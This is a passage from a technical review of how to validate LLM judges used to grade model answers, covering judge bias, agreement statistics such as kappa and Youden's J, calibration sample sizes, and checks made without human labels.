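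Something similar can happen without training if a system uses the judge, or a closely related model, as a component. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives an extreme example from search. If the evaluator defines the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a keyword-ranking method, BM25 gets a perfect score. The article argues that a leaderboard can come to rank systems by how closely they match the judge, without any obvious sign of a problem.

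Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found a large bias of this kind in search experiments. They compared search systems based on language models with "oracle" rankings, which they built by sorting documents by human relevance labels and then adding errors. The selected oracle rankings scored higher than all the systems based on language models under human labels, but lower than all of them under LLM judges. On one test collection, switching from human labels to Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge lowered the score of the oracle with no added errors from 0.89 to 0.86 and raised the score of a system using Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.75 to 0.95.

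The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge because the oracle rankings were built from the same human labels used to score them, so the oracle benefited from any labeling mistakes. Relevance is also more subjective than the correctness of a mathematical answer. But labeling errors alone can't easily explain a complete reversal, which shows how wrong a judge can be when it does nearly the same task as the system it tests.

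### What agreement alone guarantees

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a judge's agreement with human labels is weak evidence that its ranking of models is correct. Such agreement is the most common evidence that a judge is good enough.

Their Proposition 1 describes a worst case for a judge that uses its own answers as the key. Each question has two options. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and every tested model gets those 80 right plus some of the other 20. When a model gets one of the other 20 wrong, its answer matches the judge's, so the judge accepts it. When the model gets one right, the judge rejects it. Each additional question a model gets right therefore lowers its reported score by one point.

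| True success rate | Judged success rate |
|---|---|
| 82% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% |

The ranking reverses completely, even though the judge agrees with the true labels on 80% of each model's answers. For the first two models, the judge's specificity is zero and J is negative. The third model gives no incorrect answers, so specificity and J are undefined for it.

Real models don't meet these conditions exactly. A stronger model sometimes misses a question that a weaker one gets right, and with more than two options the judge and the model can choose different wrong answers. But Dorner and colleagues point to earlier work finding that better classifiers mostly get the same questions right as worse ones, plus others. They also took the ten best models as of July 2024 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and graded them using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Llama was right on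 79% of the questions. The ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. Giving the judge correct reference answers removes this problem, since the judge no longer relies on its own answers.

Proposition 2 applies to any judge with yes-or-no verdicts. If the judge agrees with the true labels on a share r of a model's answers, its errors can move the success rate by up to 1 − r in either direction. Suppose agreement is 95% for each of two models, with true success rates of 70% and 61%. If all the errors on the better model are false rejections, its judged rate is 65%. If all the errors on the weaker model are false acceptances, its judged rate is 66%. The better model then trails by 1 point, although its true rate is 9 points higher. Agreement of r on both models guarantees the right order only if the true gap is larger than 2(1 − r), which is 10 points here.

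| Agreement on each model | Smallest gap with a guaranteed order |
|---|---|
| 90% | more than 20 points |
| 95% | more than 10 points |
| 98% | more than 4 points |
| 99% | more than 2 points |

Leading models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing a correct ranking would usually require judge agreement above 99% on every model. Very few judges come close to that.

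This standard is right if the evaluator knows only the agreement rate, but it assumes the worst case, in which the two models' errors go in opposite directions. That is unlikely for a judge that is consistently strict or consistently lenient. If every error is a false rejection and agreement is 95% on both models, both scores drop by exactly 5 points and the gap doesn't change. Knowing the direction of the errors for each model can therefore be more useful than a slightly higher agreement rate.

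### Rankings compared with human rankings

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of how well rankings hold up in practice. Gera and colleagues collected responses from 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts and had 48 judges score them, producing about 1.5 million scores. Ten language models, each prompted in four ways, made up 40 of the judges. The other eight were reward models, which are trained to score the quality of responses. The researchers then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two replies is better.

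They measured the match with Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order, 0 if half are reversed, and −1 if all are reversed. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 0.83. If there were no ties, about 91% of pairs were in the same order. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82.

Errors on single responses do much less harm to a ranking if they fall evenly on all systems. A judge that makes many mistakes can therefore rank systems better than a more accurate judge whose mistakes favor one system. Gera and colleagues found that the judges that did best on a standard test of single comparisons were not always the best at ranking. How they prompted a judge mattered nearly as much as which model they used.

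Most judges were also biased for or against particular systems. They overrated the model Athene-70B so much that many ranked it first. They underrated an early GPT-4 model, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Judges whose bias varied more between systems tended to produce worse rankings (correlation −0.56). Some judges favored the system built on the same model as themselves, but not consistently.

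Some judges also exaggerated the differences between systems, whereas constant error rates would shrink them. When people preferred the stronger of two systems about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. If both rates came from the same prompts, the judge would have to choose the stronger system on more than half of the prompts where people chose the weaker one. Perhaps the judge favors the style of strong systems. Disagreement among the human voters could also explain the pattern, since it pulls the human-voted win rates toward 50%. Gera and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. Judges with this tendency ranked systems better on average, so it isn't necessarily a fault if only the order matters.

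JuStRank measures preferences rather than correctness, and its human votes and judge scores came from different prompts. Vossler and colleagues ran a test closer to reasoning evaluations. They ranked 19 models on three benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini judging the answers without reference answers. They compared these rankings with the correct ones using Spearman's correlation, which is also 1 for a perfect match.

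| Benchmark | Correlation with the correct ranking | Correct ranks inside the 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 0.92 | 56% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.88 | 47% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 0.77 | 37% |

The correlations, calculated from the average of the two judges' scores, are high for weak judges that had no answer key, so the models' broad order can be trusted. But the usual uncertainty intervals, which reflect only the choice of questions, are unreliable. The last column shows that they contained a model's correct rank about half the time or less, instead of 95% of the time.

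Vossler and colleagues also tested how much the estimated rankings changed when they allowed the judges' error rates to differ between models. On GPQA, the new rankings still correlated with the original ones at above 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH and 0.77 on MMLU-Pro. The Omni-MATH results were more fragile because many models had similar scores. Omni-MATH also used three levels of credit, and its "correct" ranking came from an LLM judge with reference solutions, so it is the least certain of the three.

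### Why rank correlation can't settle close comparisons

A correlation over a wide range of models mostly measures how well the judge separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose ten models form five pairs, with true rates near 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, and the two models in each pair differ by one point. Of the 45 possible comparisons, 40 are between models at least 14 points apart, and only the 5 within pairs are close enough to be in doubt. A judge that gets those 40 right and the other 5 wrong still has a strong correlation, with a Kendall's τ of (40 − 5)/45, or 0.78.

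In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) compared the rankings from popular automatic chatbot evaluations with Chatbot Arena's, first for all pairs of models and then only for pairs whose automatic scores were close. Agreement with Chatbot Arena fell sharply for the close pairs.

| Evaluation | τ, all pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 points apart | Less than 2 points apart |
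|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

A τ of 0.20 means that the evaluation and the human votes agree on the order of only about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Yet recent papers typically report improvements of 2 points on these evaluations, according to Xu and colleagues. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, also report a sharp decline in agreement for models of similar performance.

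Part of this decline in τ would occur even with a perfect judge, because chance affects close scores more than distant ones and the human ranking is least certain for close models. Xu and colleagues deliberately left out mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks, where correctness is easier to determine, so their figures don't apply to a judge that compares final answers with a key. But the arithmetic of the ten models applies to any kind of judge.

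The choice of systems can also lower a correlation. When Balog and colleagues compared only their oracle rankings, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a τ of 0.60 on one test collection and 0.87 on another. When they added the ordinary search systems, τ fell to 0.08 and 0.14, because the judge consistently overrated the systems based on language models. Balog and colleagues note that adding systems usually makes ranking look easier. This doesn't hold if the new systems differ from the original ones in a way that biases the judge.

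Even if one judge's ranking correlates highly with the human ranking, another judge's may not. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges compared the same nine systems, and their τ with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Nine systems form only 36 pairs, so a few reversals change τ substantially.

Xu and colleagues recommend testing whether a judge can support a claimed improvement by calculating τ only from pairs of models about as close in strength as the two being compared. For a reasoning benchmark, this means testing the judge on several models of similar strength, preferably including versions of the same model, since developers usually compare such models.

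## Validating a judge against human labels

To estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity, people grade a sample of the answers it has judged. The value of this calibration set depends on which answers it contains and how carefully people labeled them.

### Designing the study

Labelers need a written definition of "correct" before they start. In the standard protocol, according to *Judging Against the Reference*, an answer is correct if it agrees with the reference answer. Labelers who follow this rule repeat any mistakes in the reference answers, so an evaluator who wants to know how often the model is actually right has to check those answers too. The definition should also cover rounding, incomplete answers and responses that give two answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) told their judge to accept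 a response if any part of it agreed with the correct answer, and their labelers used the same criteria. Their agreement figures therefore apply to this lenient rule, and an evaluator with a stricter rule would need new labels.

The evaluator then draws answers at random from every model and difficulty level, since the judge's error rates may differ between them. Error rates also depend on the kind of wrong answer. Thakur and colleagues sorted a weak model's wrong answers to trivia questions by type. GPT-4 rejected 98% of those that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. Specificity is an average over such types, so it changes with the mix of wrong answers even if the judge's rejection rate for each type stays the same.

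Labelers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, because they may go along with them in doubtful cases. People's ratings converge when they can see one another's. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes three experts who rated a set of news summaries twice, the second time with their colleagues' first scores in view. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that increase may come from experts correcting mistakes, so discussing disputed cases is useful, but only after everyone has graded alone.

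At least two people should label each answer, and a third can settle disputes. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text. For easy tasks, a pilot can show whether one labeler is enough. Thakur and colleagues had three people grade 1,200 trivia answers. On average, each grader agreed with the majority on 98.5% of the answers, so the team used one labeler for the rest.

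The published results should include four counts for each model: correct answers accepted and rejected, and incorrect answers accepted and rejected. Readers can calculate every other statistic from these counts, but can't recover the counts from an agreement figure.

### Agreement, kappa and J on one example

Suppose people label 400 answers and find 380 correct and 20 incorrect. The judge accepts 361 of the correct answers and 4 of the incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 80%.

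Percent agreement, Pₒ, is (361 + 16)/400, or 94.25%. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance with the same formula as Scott's π, (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), but calculates the chance agreement, Pₑ, from each grader's own acceptance rate. The humans accept 95% of the answers and the judge accepts 91.25%, so Pₑ = 0.95 × 0.9125 + 0.05 × 0.0875 = 0.871. Kappa is (0.9425 − 0.871)/(1 − 0.871), or 0.55.

Scott's π uses the average of the two acceptance rates for both graders, which raises Pₑ by half the squared difference between the rates. Kappa is therefore never lower than π, and it slightly favors graders that accept different shares of the answers, an odd property for a measure of agreement. Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to π because of kappa's known theoretical problems, but the two are almost the same when the acceptance rates are close.

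Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 87.5% here. It carries the same information as Youden's J because it equals (J + 1)/2.

The next table compares this judge with one that accepts every answer. The last column shows the first judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on a set where half the answers are correct.

| | Judge, 95% correct | Accepts everything, 95% correct | Judge, 50% correct |
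|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 94.25% | 95% | 87.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Scott's π | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Percent agreement ranks the judge that accepts everything above the useful judge. Kappa and π avoid this mistake, but they give the useful judge a much lower score on the imbalanced set than on the balanced one. Only balanced accuracy and J give it the same score on both sets.

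Percent agreement has the same problem with recent models. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had language models check one another's answers to MMLU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well.

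### The case for choosing a judge by J

Collot and colleagues set three requirements for a statistic used to choose a judge. It shouldn't depend on how many answers in the calibration set are correct or on which class counts as "positive", and it should reflect both kinds of error. J meets all three. Kappa and π fail the first, as the table shows. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, ignores correct rejections. Collot and colleagues also object that kappa measures consistency between two fallible labelers, while choosing a judge requires knowing the judge's accuracy against the truth.

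One of their examples has 1,000 chatbot responses, 83 of which break a safety rule. Judge A catches 63 of these and wrongly flags 133 harmless responses. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B scores higher on percent agreement (89.5% to 84.7%), but A scores higher on J (0.61 to 0.49).

B is much better for estimating the absolute violation rate. The true rate is 8.3%, but A would report 19.6% and B 11.6%. A's extra false alarms also add noise when comparing models, so at the error rates in this example, detecting the same small difference between two models takes only about 2% fewer responses with A than with B.

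In a simulation by Collot and colleagues, J most often identified the best judge for ranking models. The simulated judges differed more than real candidates do, because the researchers drew each judge's error rates at random between 0% and 100%, making about half of the judges worse than chance. Still, percent agreement became a much poorer guide as one class became rarer, while J remained a good one. J is therefore a sensible default for choosing a judge to compare models, especially if one class is much rarer in the calibration set. Specificity matters more for measuring an absolute success rate on a hard benchmark.

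### How many labels are enough

The numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the calibration set matter more than the total. Suppose the set contains 30 incorrect answers and the judge rejects all of them. A judge that accepts 10% of incorrect answers would still reject all 30 with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The evaluator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the false acceptance rate is below about 10%. For larger samples with no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of incorrect answers.

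| Incorrect answers, all rejected | 95% upper limit on the false acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

One false acceptance among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

A 10% limit on the false acceptance rate is nearly useless on a very hard benchmark. In the earlier example, where the true success rate was 2%, the false acceptance rate had to be about 0.2%. Establishing that would require the judge to reject about 1,500 labeled incorrect answers without an error.

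These figures assume independent answers. A judge often repeats its mistakes on the same question, so ten attempts at each of three questions provide much less information than 30 answers to different questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's errors on the same question. If the judge's errors are that correlated, the 30 attempts provide about as much information as five independent answers.

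Comparing models requires enough labeled answers from each one. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the 95% interval for one judge's J on one model's biology answers ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge could have been useless or mildly informative. The paper recommends reporting J with an interval for every model, because a figure pooled across models can hide such a case. Choosing between judges is less demanding. In Collot and colleagues' simulation, labels beyond the first 1,000 to 2,000 barely improved the choice.

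### Oversampling the rarer class

In the example with 380 correct and 20 incorrect answers, almost all the uncertainty about J comes from the 20 incorrect answers. The 95% interval for J is about 0.75 ± 0.18. If the 400 labels were split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, the interval would narrow to about ± 0.06.

An even split changes the percent agreement, though, so the evaluator has to reweight it to match the actual test. If θ is the true success rate, agreement on the test is θq₁ + (1 − θ)q₀. The judge agrees with the labels on 87.5% of the balanced set, but on a test where 95% of answers are correct, agreement would be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 94.25%. Sensitivity and specificity need no adjustment if the answers within each class are a random sample.

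The difficulty is that nobody knows which answers are incorrect before labeling them. Choi and colleagues point out that finding enough of the rarer class can require extra human screening. If 5% of answers are incorrect, people have to label about 4,000 to find 200. (For correcting a success rate with the labels, an even split isn't even the best one. Choi and colleagues' formula gives about ten correct answers for each incorrect one in this example.)

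Sampling by the judge's verdict, which is available for every answer, takes less labeling. Suppose the judge accepts 9,125 of 10,000 answers and rejects 875, and people label 200 from each group. With the same error rates as before, they would find about 2 incorrect answers among the 200 accepted and 91 among the 200 rejected. The raw counts are badly misleading because rejected answers make up half the sample but less than 9% of the test.

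| | Raw sample | After weighting | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 64% | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 98% | 81% | 80% |
| Agreement | 72% | 94% | 94% |

The evaluator weights each labeled answer by the number of test answers it represents, which is 9,125/200, or about 46, for an accepted answer and 875/200, or about 4.4, for a rejected one. The gap between 81% and 80% comes from rounding the expected counts to whole answers.

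The weighted specificity still depends on only two false acceptances. If the labelers had found one, the estimate would be 90%, and with three it would be 74%. An evaluator who is mainly worried about false acceptances should therefore label more of the accepted answers, even though most of them will be correct.

### How often researchers validate their judges

Yang and colleagues surveyed 3,334 papers, of which 679 used an LLM judge. Of those 679, 254 (37%) compared the judge with human judgments. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* cites the survey as finding that fewer than 8% of studies using an LLM judge validate it against human judgment, but that figure is wrong because it is a share of all 3,334 papers.

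This figure is still low. Another 179 papers used both an LLM judge and human evaluation without reporting how well they matched. Many could easily have made the comparison, since about three quarters had measured at least one criterion both ways. The 37% is approximate because Yang and colleagues used language models to extract this information. When researchers checked 90 papers, they agreed with the model about whether a comparison was present in 89% of cases.

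The survey covers conference papers on open-ended text generation and excludes tasks whose answers can be checked exactly. A smaller survey in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) is closer to reasoning evaluations. It found 61 papers on uncertainty in generated text that used an automatic method to decide whether answers were correct. Only 14 (23%) validated the method against human judgments. The methods included text-overlap scores and exact matching as well as LLM judges.

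Ibrahim and colleagues ran a typical check of their judge. They had trained five language models to sound warmer and used GPT-4o to judge whether this made the models' answers less accurate. For the check, two of the three authors labeled 235 responses sampled across models, datasets, evaluation outcomes and levels of warmth.

| Pair of graders | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 and labeler 2 | 95.7% | 0.92 |
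| Judge and labeler 1 | 90.2% | 0.81 |
| Judge and labeler 2 | 86.0% | 0.73 |

Ibrahim and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.82 and conclude that the results validate the judge. That average includes the agreement between the two humans. Without it, the average is 0.77.

The judge disagreed with the labelers on 10% to 14% of the responses, while the study's main effect was a 7-point rise in errors after warmth training. The effect could still be real, since a judge with the same error rates on warm and original models would shrink it rather than create it. But if the judge was stricter with warm responses, part of the effect would come from the judge. The labeled sample included both kinds of model, so a separate table of the judge's errors for each could have tested this, unlike an overall kappa. The agreement figures may also not apply to the full set of responses, because the sample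 was stratified by outcome and the paper doesn't describe any reweighting.

### Benchmarks for judges

A judge benchmark is a public collection of answers with trusted labels, which lets an evaluator compare judges without collecting new labels. In JudgeBench (2025), the judge picks the better of two responses to a difficult question, and the labels are based on which response is objectively correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports that the judges tested on it, which are now old, ranged in accuracy from near chance to about 80%. The pair format also can't measure sensitivity or specificity, because the judge never has to decide whether a single answer is good enough.

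For the simpler task of comparing an answer with a reference, *CompassVerifier* (2025) reported that benchmarks were too easy to tell judges apart. For proofs, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) notes that human labels are hard to avoid and that most existing collections score each proof from 0 to 7. Calculating a judge's sensitivity and specificity from these scores requires choosing a passing score first.

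Yang and colleagues advise researchers to report a judge's results on a public benchmark if one covers their criterion, and otherwise to label a sample of their own. For success rates, this seems to rely too much on the benchmark, because a judge's error rates can differ greatly between sets of answers. A benchmark can help narrow down the candidate judges, but measuring the chosen judge's error rates still requires human labels on answers from the actual test.

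### Testing whether a judge can replace a labeler

Even good labelers sometimes disagree, so an evaluator may want to know whether the judge is any worse than another person would be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this, which requires at least three human labelers and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each label the same 100 answers. The test sets Ana's labels aside and checks, for each answer, whether Ana or the judge agrees better with Ben and Carla. Say they tie on 88 answers, Ana does better on 7 and the judge does better on 5. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as Ana on 93 answers, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 95.

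Because human labels cost more, the test allows the judge to be slightly worse, by a margin ε that the researcher chooses. The judge beats Ana if her 2-point advantage is significantly smaller than ε. With ε set at 10 points, a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the judge beats her. The procedure then repeats the comparison for Ben and Carla and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the labelers, which here means two of the three. Calderon and colleagues rank judges by the average share of items on which a judge is at least as good as a human labeler.

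In the original test's experiments, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets with some prompt. But that test needs the same people to label every item, which crowdsourced data rarely provides. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement within the group changes. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%, so if the human labels have an agreement score of 0.80, the mixed group has to stay above about 0.78. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. Whether they passed depended mainly on the dataset, so a pass on one task is weak evidence for another.

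A judge can pass this test and still give an inaccurate success rate. Suppose each labeler gets 4% of the answers wrong, split evenly between false acceptances and false rejections. The judge also gets 4% wrong, but all its errors are false acceptances. It agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other and could easily pass, yet it inflates the success rate by 4 points. Omar and colleagues designed their test for tasks where human judgment defines the right label, which they contrast with checking a mathematical answer. The test therefore suits grading proofs for partial credit better than grading short answers against a key, where the error table is more informative.

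### Answers with more than one defensible verdict

A judge and a labeler sometimes disagree without either making a mistake. If a question doesn't specify rounding, one careful person may accept an answer that another rejects. Ilia and Aziz had two people judge one model's answers to factual questions. The two people's agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88 on ordinary trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones.

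*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that labelers should be able to mark every verdict they find reasonable. If they must choose one, the label doesn't show whether they were sure, and two labelers who see the same ambiguity may resolve it differently. The usual validation method then favors the judge that resolves doubtful cases the way the labelers happened to. In an experiment with five commercial models judging whether comments were toxic, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by the paper's method. Toxicity is much more subjective than correctness, so the gap is probably smaller for most reasoning benchmarks.

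Allowing both verdicts also shows how uncertain the success rate is. Suppose labelers find 110 of 200 answers clearly correct, 70 clearly incorrect and 20 defensible either way. The true success rate is then anywhere from 55% to 65%, depending on how the 20 are counted, and a judge that makes no clear mistakes could report any figure in that range. The evaluator can report the range or write a stricter definition of a correct answer and relabel the 20. A majority vote would produce a single number but hide the fact that it depends on how the defensible answers are counted.

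### When the labels are wrong

Labelers also make plain mistakes, and even a few can badly distort the estimate for the rarer class. Suppose a perfect judge grades 1,000 answers, of which 950 are correct. A careful labeler who gets 2% wrong in each class marks 19 correct answers as incorrect and 1 incorrect answer as correct. The labeled data then contain 68 "incorrect" answers, 19 of which the judge accepted, so its false acceptance rate appears to be 28% when it is zero. The judge and labeler still agree on 98% of the answers, so the agreement rate doesn't reveal the problem.

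This is the strongest reason to use two labelers. If their mistakes are independent, both will mislabel the same answer only 0.04% of the time. They will disagree on about 39 of every 1,000 answers, and if a third person settles those correctly, the measured false acceptance rate falls below 1%. Rechecking only the answers on which the judge and the label disagree takes less work, but it biases the result in the judge's favor because it misses the cases where both are wrong.

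Mistakes that the judge and the labelers share are more dangerous. If a wrong solution convinces all of them, it appears in the error table as a success. Agreement between labelers can't rule this out. In the summary ratings that Narayanan studied, a judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality measured, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' ratings. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the others, so they weren't rating at random, but they seem to have been rating something different from what the experts rated. Summary quality is more a matter of taste than the correctness of a physics answer, but labelers who lack the necessary expertise could just as consistently reward a solution for sounding right.

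Statistical models can allow for some of these errors. Ilia and Aziz treat the correctness of each answer as unknown and estimate it together with the judges' sensitivity and specificity, so the human label counts as strong evidence rather than the truth. The resulting intervals include uncertainty from both the labels and the small sample. But no such model can detect a mistake that all the graders share unless someone with better information checks the answer.

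## Checking a judge without human labels

Evaluators without human labels can still test a judge by running it again, rewording its prompt, giving it answers they already know to be right or wrong, or comparing it with another judge. These checks can expose a bad judge, but passing them doesn't prove that a judge is reliable, because it may make the same mistake every time and other judges may make it too.

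### Repeating the judge

Running a judge several times on the same answers measures its randomness, which depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work showing that judges repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Researchers ran GPT-4o mini ten times on the same answers for *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector. The variation between runs was small compared with the full range of scores but about as large as the typical gap between neighboring models in the ranking.

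A majority vote over several runs removes much of this noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. But the 50-run majority is only the judge's usual verdict, which can be wrong.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models grade answers to reasoning questions ten times each. If two verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of ρ, then n verdicts carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For Gemma 3 1B, ρ was 0.885, so ten verdicts were worth 1.12 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.13. Gemma 3 1B was the most repeatable of the seven judges when they had the reference answer, and also the worst. It accepted 88% of the correct answers and 79% of the incorrect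 ones, so its J, the difference between those rates, was only 0.09.

Larger judges can also be consistent but biased. Norman and colleagues found two judges that favored one position when comparing two responses, despite test–retest reliability above 0.95. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the response in its favored position 62.5% of the time, although each response appeared equally often in each position.

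### Rewording the prompt

If two prompts ask for the same decision in different words, a good judge should give the same verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 25 judges and 880 items. In one pair of prompts, one asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". Each judge was run twice on both versions, which separates the effect of the wording from ordinary randomness. For example, if a judge gives the same verdict 97% of the time when a prompt is repeated exactly and 92% of the time across two wordings, the change in wording reduces agreement by 5 points.

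Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. Agreement fell most when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, roughly three times as much as on the next most sensitive task. This check may therefore be more necessary when grading proofs for partial credit than when grading short answers.

A very noisy judge can look insensitive to wording because its agreement with itself is already so low that a change in wording can't lower it much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the result if a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on the same prompt.

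The evaluator should also compare the success rates from the two prompts, since verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out in the rate. The check doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth. The new wording may also have changed the grading standard, for instance by replacing "correct" with "complete".

### Planting answers known to be right or wrong

An evaluator can mix unmarked test answers into the batch that the judge grades. A reference answer written in another form should pass. The same answer with its sign changed should fail, as should an empty response or the reference answer to another question. The results give the judge's sensitivity and specificity on these test answers without any new labeling. A few dozen test answers would have revealed Gemma 3 1B's tendency to accept wrong answers, if it had accepted the wrong test answers as readily as it accepted the incorrect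 answers in the experiment.

Real mistakes may be harder for a judge to catch than planted ones. Suppose a judge rejects all 100 answers in which the evaluator replaced the final number at random, but accepts 15% of a strong model's wrong answers because they come with plausible reasoning. Its specificity is then 100% on the planted errors but only 85% on the actual test. A more realistic check uses models' real wrong answers from a public dataset with trusted labels.

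A judge also must not be able to pick out the planted answers without assessing their content. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark partly because the better response always came first, so a judge that always chose the first response looked perfect. One of the benchmark's prompts also reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every judge look less stable than it was. The rebuilt version at first had similar faults, including a choice of prompt that revealed the right answer.

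The same could happen with planted answers if all the correct ones are short and all the incorrect ones are long. An evaluator can test for this by applying a trivial rule, such as "accept every short answer", and checking whether it does badly.

### Looking for impossible results

Sometimes the totals alone show that something has gone wrong. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked a model trivia questions, challenged its answers and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge its final answers. In their first run, the program recorded 190 answers as correct, 10 as retracted and none as incorrect. It also reported that the model, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, had answered every question correctly before the challenge.

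The researchers knew the reported success rate was impossible because they had read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer. The judge had labeled such answers "INCORRECT", but the program searched each verdict for "CORRECT" first. Since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program counted every rejection as an acceptance. The researchers fixed this by matching whole words and checking for "INCORRECT" first. They had saved the model's responses, so they only had to rerun the grading, which takes minutes. In the later main run, the judge marked 82.4% of the model's initial answers correct, even though the researchers had chosen most of the questions because the model could answer them.

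This check catches only errors large enough to make the totals implausible. If the judge had usually written "WRONG" and used "INCORRECT" for 5% of the answers, the same bug would have raised the success rate by 5 points without producing a suspicious total. Comparing a sample of the judge's full responses with the recorded verdicts would probably reveal the bug.

An evaluator can also check how much unreadable verdicts could change a success rate by calculating it three times, counting them as acceptances, counting them as rejections and leaving them out. Zhang and Martinez did this for the error rates in their experiment, where 5.8% of the judges' responses contained no readable verdict. The sum of the two error rates changed by at most 6.1 points.

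### Regrading with a second judge

A second judge can show whether a result depends on the first judge's standards. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage in the question. Grok 4.3 graded the responses using a reference answer and a worked solution, and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded a sample.

| | Gemini accepts | Gemini rejects | Total |
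|---|---|---|---|
| Grok accepts | 1,485 | 6 | 1,491 |
| Grok rejects | 56 | 1,087 | 1,143 |
| Total | 1,541 | 1,093 | 2,634 |

The judges agreed on 97.6% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.95. Gemini was slightly more lenient and gave a success rate of 58.5%, compared with Grok's 56.6%. But the irrelevant passage lowered the success rate by almost the same amount under both judges, 15.0 points with Grok and 15.2 with Gemini. The choice of judge therefore affected the success rate more than it affected the measured effect of the passage.

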